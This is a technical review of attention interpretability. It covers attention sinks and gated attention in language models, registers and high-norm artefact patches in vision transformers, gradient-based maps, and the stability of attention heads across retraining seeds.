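Softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to 1, even when no token is relevant, as the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) explains. If a head can attend only to two tokens with one-dimensional values of 2 and 3, its output must lie between 2 and 3, so it cannot output 0 and leave the residual stream unchanged. If a third token has a value of 0, the head can put nearly all its weight there and output almost 0. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers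 a task in which a model must combine the context at one trigger token and output zero everywhere else. It proves that any softmax attention model that solves this task must develop a sink, however it was trained. Attention that uses ReLU, a function that can return exactly zero, solves the same task without one.

In a text generator, every later token can attend to the first token, but the first can attend only to itself, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. BERT has no mask that limits tokens to attending to earlier ones, but its separator token is present in every input, which Clark and colleagues suggest is one reason heads use it.

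**The first token's key aligns with other tokens' queries.** Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) examined LLaMA3-8B in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. From about layer 2, the first token's vector is far longer than the others, with most of its length in a few components. Layer normalization shrinks the remaining components, so the token's key points in an unusual direction, at a small angle to other tokens' queries. The key is short, but the angle is small enough to produce a high score.

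The first token's value vector is also much shorter than average, so the token adds little to a head's output even when it receives most of the head's attention.

The attention sink does not have to be the first token. Gu and colleagues trained small models on texts whose first two tokens were random, and the sink moved mainly to the second token. When they put the same token in the second or third position of every text, the sink moved to that token. In Mistral and LLaMA models, the sink disappeared when the input repeated a single token, because every position then had the same vector and none stood out.

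Attention sinks dominate almost every layer above the lowest ones. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token is low in the initial layers and jumps at around layer 2, just as that token's vector becomes very long. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of its attention on average. In texts of 64 tokens, 99 per cent of the heads in LLaMA3-8B met this threshold, as did 92 per cent in LLaMA2-7B and 77 per cent in GPT2-XL. A raw attention map from almost any layer of such a model will therefore show mainly the first token.

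### What removing a sink does to a map

Most people who plot attention from these models drop the sink and rescale the other weights. Take a text that consists of a start marker and the words "very dull film", and two heads whose weights from the last position are:

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 1 rescaled | Head 2 rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.83 | 0.04 | – | – |
| "very" | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
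| "dull" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| "film" | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

Rescaling does not change the ranking of the words within each head. But it multiplies the word weights by 5.9 in head 1 and by only 1.04 in head 2, so head 1, which put little weight on the words, now appears to attend to them as much as head 2 does.

The order of averaging and rescaling affects the combined map. Averaging the heads, then dropping the marker and rescaling, gives 0.27 for "dull" and 0.44 for "film". Rescaling each head before averaging gives 0.40 for "dull" and 0.36 for "film", which reverses their ranking. Both procedures fit the description "we removed the first token and renormalised", so two teams could follow it and report different top words.

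The effect is also large in rollout. With half of each new vector assigned to the residual stream, the three words in head 1 together supply 0.17/2, or 8.5 per cent, of the new vector. Removing the sink before multiplying the attention matrices raises their share to 50 per cent. Removing it only from the final map avoids this increase. However, rollout ignores the length of the value vectors, so it still attributes most of what the head moved to the start marker.

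### Models without sinks

Gu and colleagues tested the role of softmax by changing it. They first gave each head an extra learned key with its value fixed at zero. In models of about 60 million parameters, this key absorbed the attention that had gone to the first token, and the share of heads with a sink there fell from 18 per cent to zero. They then replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token independently between 0 and 1, so the weights no longer had to sum to 1. In models with a billion parameters, this reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent and made predictions only slightly worse. In the small models, forcing the sigmoid weights to sum to 1 brought the sink back. This is strong evidence that normalization is at least part of the cause of sinks.

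*Gated attention* keeps softmax but multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector of the token that gathers the information. A head with nothing to add can then close its gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of gate in models with 15 billion parameters:

| Gate | Average attention to the first token | Average largest activation |
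|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate gate for each component of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the values instead of the output | 29.7% | 125 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 |
| Unable to go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

In layer 21, which had a particularly strong sink, the first token's share of attention fell from 83 to 4 per cent. The weaker variants suggest that a gate must be able to close almost completely, and separately for each head and each token that gathers information. Gating the values removed most of the very large activations but left a substantial sink, so sinks don't require those activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also tracked models during training and found that attention became concentrated on the first token in models without a gate, but largely did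 not in gated models.

Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce the effect of gating in models with about a million parameters, but changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. They conclude that the objective, not the architecture, produces the sink, which seems too strong given Gu and colleagues' results with the sigmoid. More likely, the objective determines how often heads need to do nothing, and softmax constrains how they distribute attention when that happens. Results from models this small are also weak evidence about gating in models 15,000 times larger.

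The extra key and the gate are closely related. If a head has scores $s_j$, and the extra key has a score of $b$ and a value of zero, the new output is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}v_j}{e^{b}+\sum_j e^{s_j}}=\sigma\Big(\ln\sum_j e^{s_j}-b\Big)\,y$$

where $y$ is the ordinary softmax output and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The extra key therefore works as a gate that closes when all the scores are low. But the two designs put the information about an idle head in different places. With an extra key, the weights on the real tokens sum to less than 1, and the shortfall shows how little the head is doing. With a separate gate, they still sum to 1. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), which also uses gated attention, notes that the gate leaves the softmax unchanged and only controls how strongly each head contributes.

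An attention map from a gated model may therefore look cleaner and still mislead. In Qiu and colleagues' best model, the average gate value was only 0.116. If one head gives "dull" a weight of 0.9 with a gate value of 0.01, and another gives "film" a weight of 0.3 with a gate value of 0.9, the gated weights are 0.009 and 0.27. A map of the attention weights alone would still rank "dull" first.

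## What attention weights carry at each layer of a vision transformer

In the late layers of a vision transformer, as in those of a language model, the vector at a position no longer represents a single token. An attention map for an image still shows each position's weight over the pixels that position started with, even though some models reuse a few background positions to store information about the whole image.

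### One image through twelve layers

Take a 224 × 224 pixel photograph of an aeroplane in a clear sky, cut into 196 patches. To see how far information travels in a layer, researchers compute each head's attention distance, which is the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention:

$$D=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\|p_i-p_j\|$$

Here $n$ is the number of patches and $p_i$ is the position of patch $i$ in the image. A head in which each patch attends only to the patch beside it has a distance of 16 pixels, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over the image has a distance of about 117 pixels.

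Dosovitskiy and colleagues found both local and global heads in the lowest layers of ViT, and attention distance increased with depth. A patch can therefore take in content from a far corner of the image in the first layer, which the small filters of a convolutional network don't allow. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu and colleagues (2021) found the same mixture in the early layers of large models, while nearly all heads in the last layers were global. With less training data, the early local heads mostly failed to develop.

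In models trained in very different ways, *Teaching Matters* later found local heads that attend to an adjacent patch in one fixed direction, such as left. Its supplement reports that all the models distinguish prominent foreground objects by the early to middle layers, and that the order of local and global processing depends mainly on the training method.

Attention distance understates how much the late layers mix, because the patch next door may already contain content from much further away.

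The class token picks up class information late. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) studied small 12-layer models from the DINOv2 and DINOv3 families, the successors of DINO. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's vectors without changing the model, on the class token at each layer. Classification emerged only at layers 11 and 12 (10 and 11 in the paper, which counts from 0).

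They also tested how well patch vectors identify a place in the picture. Given two differently cropped and recoloured versions of an image, they matched each patch in one to the most similar patch vector in the other. Matching was most accurate in layers 7 to 9 and then got worse, except in DINOv3, which still matched 78.9 per cent of patches to within one patch of the correct position at layer 12. In the other models, the patches become less specific to their places just as the class becomes readable from the class token, so a map from layer 8 is better tied to places in the picture than one from layer 12, which is closer to the decision.

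### Where the gradient disappears

Chefer and colleagues' warning that Grad-CAM fails on the final vectors of a model that classifies from the class token alone follows from the last attention step. With a single head, and leaving out normalization and the output matrix, this step computes

$$z_{[CLS]}=x_{[CLS]}+\sum_j \alpha_{[CLS],j}\,v_j$$

where $x_{[CLS]}$ is the class token's vector on entering the layer and $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. The feed-forward network and the classifier then turn $z_{[CLS]}$ into the class score $f_c$. The layer also computes a new vector $z_j$ for each of the 196 patches, but no later step uses these vectors. Changing one of them has no effect on the score, so $\partial f_c/\partial z_j=0$ for every patch.

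The classifier never reads the patches' final vectors, so Grad-CAM's gradients, averaged over the patches, are all zero, and so is its map. If the code includes the class token in the average, the map is faint but not zero. A gradient of 1.97 at the class token becomes 0.01 when averaged with 196 zeros, and plotting software that stretches every map to full brightness hides how small the values are. The plotted map shows roughly how each patch would score if the classifier read that patch's final vector.

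One step earlier the gradient is present, because the patch vectors that enter the last layer supply the keys and values that the class token uses. Through the values alone, the gradient at $v_j$ equals the gradient at the class token multiplied by $\alpha_{[CLS],j}$. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* takes its gradients at this point and scores patch $i$ for class $c$ as

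$$S_{i,c}=\sum_k T_{ik}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial T_{ik}}$$

where $T_{ik}$ is component $k$ of the patch's vector on entering the last attention layer. The paper reports far better results with the vectors after that layer's normalization than with those before it. "Gradients at the last layer" can therefore refer to at least three calculations, one of which returns nothing. The paper also acknowledges that its scores explain only the last layer and the classifier, and may not explain the layers before them.

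Whether the gradient is missing depends on the classifier. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of vision transformer, Swin and PVT, that have no class token and average the final patch vectors instead, so every patch receives a gradient. One standard classifier for DINOv2 uses both the class token and the average of the patches, so the same trained model can give a blank map with one classifier and a full map with another.

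### A patch position need not stand for its pixels

How much a deep vector still reveals about its place in the image varies greatly between models. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a patch's grid position from its final vector. They tested the few patches with unusually long vectors separately. These are the results for the remaining patches:

| Model | Training | Correct position | Average error, in patches | Error from always guessing the centre |
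|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | without labels | 45.5% | 0.67 | 14.15 |
| DeiT3-M | with labels | 7.5% | 4.29 | 5.35 |
| OpenCLIP-B | with captions | 6.8% | 3.87 | 5.35 |

Baxevanakis and colleagues credit DINOv2's good result to the part of its training in which it predicts the content of hidden patches. In the other two models, the probe did only a little better than guessing the centre. The link between a late position and its pixels therefore can't be assumed in such models, though this result doesn't prove that the vectors have lost the information about their pixels. A vector could drop its position code and still describe what was there, or it could store the position in a form that a linear probe can't read.

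Direct evidence also shows that patch vectors contain content from the rest of the image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, gave a classifier the final vector of a single ordinary patch from DINOv2-g, chosen at random. The classifier chose the correct class from ImageNet's 1,000 for 65.8 per cent of images, although a 14 × 14 pixel patch rarely shows enough to identify the class. When the class token attends to a patch of sky in the last layer, it may therefore be taking in information about an aeroplane elsewhere in the image.

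### High-norm patches in the background

Darcet and colleagues noticed isolated bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps, often in empty background, that the older DINO's maps did not have. The spots corresponded to patches whose final vectors were about ten times as long as the others. In the 40-layer DINOv2 ViT-g, most patches had a norm (vector length) below 100, while 2.37 per cent exceeded 150, a cut-off chosen by hand. These high-norm patches become distinct from the rest around layer 15, and they appear only after the first third of training. They tend to look like their neighbours, as in a clear sky, and occur more often near the edge of the picture.

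Darcet and colleagues repeated the single-vector classification test with high-norm patches. These are the accuracies in per cent on ImageNet and on three datasets that require fine distinctions:

| Vector given to the classifier | ImageNet | Aircraft | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.3 | 91.5 |
| Ordinary patch | 65.8 | 17.1 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| High-norm patch | 69.0 | 79.1 | 84.9 | 85.2 |

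A single high-norm patch, probably showing only background, is enough to identify the type of aircraft in an image four times out of five. But a probe found the correct position of only 22.8 per cent of high-norm patches, compared with 41.7 per cent of ordinary ones, and reconstructed the pixels of high-norm patches less accurately. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model reuses patches with redundant content to store information about the whole image.

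These patches receive a lot of attention from the class token, much like attention sinks in language models. Suppose one sky patch receives a weight of 0.30 and forty patches on an aeroplane receive 0.01 each. The aeroplane gets more attention in total (0.40), but a plot scaled to the largest weight shows each of its patches at about 3 per cent of full brightness, so the viewer mainly sees the sky patch.

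Studies disagree about which models have high-norm patches. Darcet and colleagues found them in only the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes (ViT-L and above), but also in base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in the smaller DeiT3-S, which suggests that size alone doesn't determine whether they appear. In DINOv2-L, they found bright spots in the attention map at patches whose norms were not unusually high. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also reports artefact patches with low norms. Filtering out high-norm patches would miss both these artefacts and the bright spots in DINOv2-L.

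The disagreement is partly due to different definitions of an outlier. Darcet and colleagues used a fixed cut-off, whereas Baxevanakis and colleagues counted the top 2 per cent of norms as outliers in several of their tests. Under the second definition, every model has outliers, including DINOv2-S, which Baxevanakis and colleagues say has none.

### What trained registers change

Darcet and colleagues remedy this by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input. Registers have learned starting values and take part in attention like the class token, but the model discards them at the end. In models trained with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared and the registers had the high norms instead. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, but Darcet and colleagues used four, which adds less than 2 per cent to the computation. For DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy rose from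 84.3 to 84.8 per cent.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" measured localization with LOST, a method that finds objects without labels, and counted the share of images in which the box LOST predicted matched a true object. On one photo dataset, adding registers raised this share from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent for DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 per cent for DeiT-III, but lowered it slightly for OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent. The original DINO, without registers, scored higher than all three, at 61.9 per cent.

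These figures are only indirect evidence about attention maps, because LOST used the models' key vectors (for DINOv2) or value vectors (for the other two), not attention weights. The evidence that registers clean up the attention maps themselves comes from looking at the maps. OpenCLIP's value vectors showed no artefacts even without registers, which suggests that the value matrix removes whatever makes these patches unusual. A head could then attend strongly to a high-norm patch and move little of its unusual content, much like a head that attends to a sink with a short value vector.

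Registers remove the bright spots from the image, but much of the attention still falls outside the image patches. In the last layer of the small models that Parodi and colleagues tested, the class token gave 17.9 per cent of its attention to registers in DINOv2 and 29.1 per cent in DINOv3. A plot that shows only the patches hides this share, just as plots for text leave out the start marker.

Parodi and colleagues tested whether the class token attends to registers to fetch a summary of the image by replacing the registers' vectors after each layer. Setting them to zero cut classification accuracy by 18.9 percentage points in DINOv2 and 36.6 in DINOv3. Replacing them with their average over 5,000 images changed accuracy by only −0.3 and +0.1 points, and barely altered the last layer's attention. So classification in these models depends on having typical values in the register positions,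 but not on anything specific to the image, even though a probe can read the class from a register. The high accuracy of high-norm patches in the table above comes from the same kind of probe, so it shows what those patches contain but not whether the model uses it.

### Registers for models that already exist

Retraining a large model to add registers takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced where the long vectors come from, then found a way to add a register without training. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the long vectors appear after the feed-forward network of layer 6 (in the paper's numbering), and strong attention to the same patches follows immediately. Fewer than ten neurons in that network had consistently large activations at these patches.

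The method works as follows:

1. Find the neurons that are most active at high-norm patches, averaged over many images.
2. Add one extra token to the input, with a vector of zeros.
3. While the model runs, copy each of these neurons' highest activation to the extra token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

The long vector then forms at the extra token, and the spots vanish from the image. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where the model matches images to class names without further training, stayed at 71.3 per cent for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and 76.4 per cent for ViT-L/14. Switching the neurons off without moving their activity to another token lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 20 per cent.

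Jiang and colleagues could also move the activity to patches of their choice, and even made the bright spots form a heart. This is strong evidence against using such spots to infer what the pixels beneath them show. An attention map with a heart in the sky would correctly show where the class token attended, even though nothing in the photograph is heart-shaped. Jiang and colleagues report that the extra token improved object discovery by 20 points and attention-based segmentation by 5. The token makes the map easier to read by moving storage out of the image, but these gains in localization don't establish that the remaining patches are ranked by their effect on the class score.

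Chen and colleagues' method requires some training but no labels. Shifting an image by a few patches also shifts the features of its objects, but the artefacts don't shift by the same amount. Averaging the patch vectors over many shifted and mirrored copies, after moving each back into place, therefore blurs out the artefacts. Chen and colleagues then train a copy of the model with added registers to reproduce the averaged vectors from a single image, keeping most of its weights fixed. Across eight segmentation benchmarks, the average overlap with the true regions was 41.9 per cent, compared with 32.2 for the simpler method they built on. These results again measure localization using patch vectors. Shifting the image is also an easy way to check a suspicious attention map, because a bright spot that stays behind when its supposed object moves is probably an artefact.

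### Choosing layers and heads

If the last layer is a poor default, a better choice of layers or heads should produce measurably better maps. Three recent methods test versions of this idea, and they measure different things.

Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, looked for heads that separate objects from background. For each head, their method, Object-DINO, compares the patches' queries with one another, does the same for keys and for values, and averages the three similarity maps. It then sorts all the model's heads into five groups by how similar their maps are and keeps the group with the most last-layer heads. The method does not use the class token or its attention weights.

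Across 4,000 photographs, four of the twelve last-layer heads rarely belonged to this group, while many heads in layers 9 to 11 did (8 to 10 in the paper, which counts from 0). Rawlekar and colleagues then used the selected heads in TokenCut, another method for finding objects without labels. On DINOv3, TokenCut found the object in 26.0 per cent of images with its usual last-layer keys, 27.5 per cent with selected heads from the last layer, and 30.8 per cent with selected heads from all layers. The first gain doesn't come only from dropping bad heads, because that step also replaced keys with the three-part similarity. The step from the last layer to all layers is a cleaner comparison and accounts for most of the improvement.

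Object-DINO shows that using several layers improves localization, but Rawlekar and colleagues did not test whether removing patches lowers a class score. A head that outlines an aeroplane well may have little to do with how a classifier recognises it.

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, keep all layers and filter the result. They run attention rollout separately for each head number, then set every value to 1 if it lies at least $K$ standard deviations above that head's mean and to 0 otherwise. The final map adds up these filtered maps, weighting each by its largest original value. A second version multiplies the attention weights by class gradients first. They compared the maps with records of where people looked at pictures of Mexican buildings, and with SALICON, a dataset in which people pointed with a mouse. They also ran deletion tests, where a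 lower score means that the model's confidence fell faster:

| Method | Match with gaze, buildings | Match with pointing, SALICON | Deletion, buildings | Deletion, SALICON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.345 | 0.324 |
| Filtered rollout | 0.450 | 0.603 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| Filtered, with class gradients | 0.489 | 0.676 | 0.282 | 0.321 |
| AttnLRP | 0.417 | 0.673 | 0.315 | 0.312 |

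Filtering made the maps more like human attention on both datasets. It improved the deletion score modestly on the buildings dataset and hardly at all on SALICON, so the evidence is stronger for better plausibility than for better faithfulness. The filtered maps also changed less than plain rollout maps when Ayyar and colleagues slightly altered the image.

But the method has its own reproducibility problem. It multiplies each head by the head with the same number in the next layer, although the numbering is arbitrary and each head reads the combined output of all the heads below it. Renumbering the heads within a layer, along with their matrices, can therefore change the map without changing any prediction.

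SkipPLUS provides the best evidence that the choice of layers affects faithfulness. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, take any explanation method $A$, apply it to the part of the model from layer $l$ to the output, and add up the maps for every starting layer in the second half:

$$\text{map}=\sum_{l=\lceil L/2\rceil+1}^{L}A(f_l)(x_l)$$

Here $f_l$ is the model from layer $l$ onwards, $x_l$ contains the vectors that enter that layer, and $L$ is the number of layers. A 12-layer model contributes maps that start at layers 7 to 12. Mehri and colleagues chose the midpoint by trying different starting layers, so the best starting layer could differ in other models.

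SkipPLUS was tested on three image classifiers, one of them trained on X-rays, with deletion and insertion tests that removed patches from the input instead of painting over them. On ImageNet, the maps were also compared with the outlines of labelled objects. The best combination was SkipPLUS with DecompX, a successor of GlobEnc and ALTI that follows each token's contribution through the layers. It beat plain DecompX, rollout and the gradient-based methods on nearly every test. The exception was insertion on EVA Large, where a method that multiplies attention, inputs and gradients did slightly better. Insertion is also the weaker test here, because these models often recognise an image from scattered patches, so even randomly chosen ones scored well.

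SkipPLUS improved both localization and faithfulness. This is a little surprising, because a map that starts at layer 7 assigns credit to vectors that already mix information from different patches, then displays that credit on the original pixels. The deletion results suggest that in these three models, a mid-layer position still represents its own patch well enough for the ranking to work. In a model with many high-norm patches, the same procedure could assign credit to uninformative background, such as empty sky.

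Mehri and colleagues also found that rollout, which multiplies the layers' matrices together, can fail in one model and work in another. ALTI with rollout did worse than random on ViT-Base, because multiplying the zeros in its matrices left the map almost blank, but it was competitive on EVA Large. GlobEnc with rollout instead failed on EVA Large, where its scores shrank almost to nothing, but not on ViT-Base.

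## Whether attention patterns survive retraining

Most of the experiments described so far used a single trained copy of each model. Retraining a model with only the random seed changed may produce equally accurate predictions but quite different attention weights. To tell whether an attention pattern has survived retraining, researchers first need to know which heads in the two models to compare.

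### Why head 3 has no fixed counterpart

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads, along with their matrices, leaves the model's computation unchanged. Twelve heads can be arranged in about 479 million orders, and training from random initial weights settles on one of them by chance. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that there is no intrinsic reason for the first head of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data. Comparing heads across models by their position number is therefore meaningless, and researchers must first match the heads by what they do.

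A head's attention matrix is easier to compare across refits than its learned matrices, because its rows and columns stand for the tokens of the text, which are the same for every refit. The learned matrices can look unrelated even when two models produce identical attention weights. This happens when one model's queries and keys are the other's under the same rotation, which leaves every dot product between them unchanged.

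Retrained models can also differ in ways that no reordering or rotation will undo. To choose between "do" and "does", one model might have a head that carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural directly to the verb, while another passes it through an intermediate word over two layers. Both choose the right verb, which is all that training rewards. Even a single model can contain more than one solution, such as backup heads that take over when researchers disable the heads it normally uses.

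### A stability score for heads

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 1,210 small GPT-like models to measure how well attention heads survive retraining. They varied the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), the optimizer, and whether the layers had feed-forward networks, and they trained each of the 24 resulting configurations 50 times. They also trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, five times with each of two optimizers.

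They score each head of one refit, the anchor, as follows:

1. Run 100 prompts through the anchor and another refit. The prompts are unfinished pieces of text, such as story openings, dialogues and bits of code.
2. For each prompt, write the head's attention matrix as one long vector and compute its cosine similarity with the matrix of a head in the same layer of the other refit. Average over the prompts.
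3. Do this for every head in that layer and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat with each of the other refits and average the results.

For head $i$ of anchor $m$, with $N$ refits and a set of prompts $P$, the stability score is

$$S_i^{(m)}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\ \max_j\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_i^{m}(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\big)$$

where $A_i^{m}(p)$ is the attention matrix of head $i$ for prompt $p$, and $j$ runs over the heads in the same layer of refit $n$. Attention weights are never negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

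Take a prompt of two tokens and models with two heads per layer. The first token can attend only to itself, so a head's matrix depends on one number, the weight that the second token gives to the first. Suppose this weight is 0.9 and 0.1 for the anchor's two heads, and 0.2 and 0.8 for the refit's. The first anchor head then has the vector (1, 0, 0.9, 0.1), and the cosines are:

| | Refit head 1 (weight 0.2) | Refit head 2 (weight 0.8) |
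|---|---|---|
| Anchor head 1 (weight 0.9) | 0.72 | 0.995 |
| Anchor head 2 (weight 0.1) | 0.995 | 0.72 |

Comparing heads by number gives 0.72 for both. Comparing each head with its best match gives 0.995, because the refit has learned nearly the same two heads in the opposite order.

### Heads in the middle layers change most

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the output. Heads within a layer sometimes differed considerably. Bali and colleagues found that the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and that in the 8- and 12-layer models the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 per cent of the way up. The 12-layer models were also trained on different data and more of it (9 billion tokens instead of 2 billion), so depth may not be the only reason they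 differ from the 8-layer models.

The choice of optimizer mattered too. AdamW is a version of the standard Adam optimizer that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. It clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward networks, while leaving their ability to predict held-out text almost unchanged. Shallow models with feed-forward networks gained little. Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.03 to −0.84. (The perfect correlations they list for 2-layer models mean nothing, since two points always lie on a line.)

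Limiting how much information attention can carry between patches also seems to produce repeatable heads in a vision transformer. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026), the heads that remained active under a tight limit agreed closely across three seeds. This may be because training has fewer possible solutions when there are fewer ways to route information.

Unstable heads can still be important. Bali and colleagues switched off one head at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In the deeper layers, less stable heads tended to matter more, though the correlations were small and noisy, and each was calculated from only the heads in a single layer.

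The residual stream appeared steadier than the heads that write to it, which could help explain how refits with different heads produce similar outputs. Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream's stability with centered kernel alignment, which checks whether inputs with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in another. A score of 0.9 on that measure and an attention cosine of 0.7 are on different scales, so it is hard to say how much steadier the residual stream is.

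### How far to trust the score

A stability of 0.70 doesn't necessarily indicate substantial agreement, since heads with nearly opposite behaviour score 0.72 in the two-token example. They score this high because the mask makes the first token attend only to itself in every model. The effect is smaller in longer prompts. A head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first agree only in the first two rows, so their cosine is $2/n$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens, which is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50.

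Bali and colleagues found that stability dropped sharply, especially in the middle layers, when they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They think longer prompts allow more varied interactions between tokens. That may be right, but some of the drop would happen anyway, because less of the agreement is forced in longer prompts.

Attention sinks can raise the score at any length. The models' published configuration adds a start marker to the text by default, and the score's calculation does not remove it. Suppose two heads each give the marker 0.8 of their attention and the remaining 0.2 to a different word. The cosine for that row is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94, yet a heat map that leaves out the marker would show no overlap between the heads.

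This could account for some of the high stability outside the middle layers. Heads in the early and late layers also resembled the other heads in their own layer, while middle-layer heads were the most distinct. If all the heads in a layer look alike, almost any of them will be a good match. A more informative score would leave out the start marker and compare the best match with the similarity of two random heads.

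The gain from AdamW may have a similar cause. Suppose one head gives two tokens scores of 4 and 0, and another head gives them 0 and 4. The two heads' attention weights have a cosine similarity of 0.04. If smaller query and key weights reduce the 4s to 1s, softmax spreads the attention more evenly and the similarity rises to 0.65, even though each head still attends most to a different token.

Choosing the best match introduces its own bias, since the maximum tends to rise with the number of candidates. This may be why the gap between layers was somewhat smaller in models with 16 heads per layer than in models with 8. The matching also isn't one-to-one. If both anchor heads in the example had a weight of 0.9, and the refit's heads had 0.9 and 0.1, both anchor heads would perfectly match the same refit head. With the refit as the anchor, the scores would be 1.0 and 0.65. The result can therefore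 depend on which model is the anchor, and the matching misses a head that exists only in the other refit.

Still, the dip in the middle layers is probably real, although its position is better supported than the exact values of 0.70 and 1.0. Every layer of a given model has the same number of heads, so choosing the maximum cannot by itself produce a dip. Bali and colleagues also let each head match a head in any layer, and most of the best matches still came from the same layer, which would be unlikely if the score reflected only sinks. Middle-layer heads matched heads in neighbouring layers more often, but their stability remained lower even when those matches counted.

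### The same head in a different layer

Trott avoids matching by looking for heads with a known behaviour, in this case attending to the previous token. A head's score is the average weight that each token after the first in a sentence gives to the token before it. Trott computed this score for every head in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, which have 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of language models whose developers also released copies saved during training.

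In all four model sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The larger models developed them slightly earlier and more quickly, and their strongest heads put more weight on the previous token. The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, but any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly.

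The heads' positions were much less consistent. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, they tended only weakly to form near the middle.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split for a more specialised pattern, in which a head attends from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb". The strongest such head formed in layer 3 in about half of the nine Pythia-14M seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. The largest change in attention came between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, whichever layer the head was in. Rivière and Trott examined 154 checkpoints of each model, so the timing is well established.

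Someone who found this pattern in layer 3 and checked only layer 3 of a refit would therefore miss it about half the time. Such a head would also count as unstable under Bali and colleagues' same-layer score, even if the refit had an excellent match one layer later.

An attention pattern that recurs in every retraining run can still be mislabeled, because a head's function is harder to establish than its location. In the main release of Pythia-14M, the strongest head gave "marinated" an average of 0.76 of its attention in sentences of this kind. But when Rivière and Trott inserted words to make phrases like "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of". It seems to be largely a previous-token head, and the relevant word happened to be the previous token in the original sentences. Disabling the head did make the model worse at telling the meanings apart, so it contributes to the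 task but is not specific to it.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

All these models started from random weights. Most text classifiers don't. Researchers usually take one pretrained model, such as BERT, add a small classification head (an output layer, unrelated to attention heads) and fine-tune the result on labelled examples. Changing the seed at this stage is a much milder test:

| | New pretraining seed | New fine-tuning seed |
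|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices at the start | random | identical |
| Numbering of the heads | arbitrary | probably carries over |
| What the seed changes | the whole model's initial weights | the classification head's initial weights, the order of examples, and which neurons dropout switches off |
| What stability would suggest | the architecture and data favour the pattern | fine-tuning preserves the pattern or reliably produces it |

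Fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model may have similar attention patterns only because they started from the same weights. This shared starting point also makes disagreement between them more worrying.

Ferrando and colleagues compared explanations across ten BERT models with different pretraining seeds, after fine-tuning each on sentences from film reviews. Explanations from ALTI, their method based on the vectors each layer mixes, were more alike across the models than those from gradient-based methods. This may be because gradients also depend on the classification head, another source of random variation, while ALTI stops at the class token's final vector.

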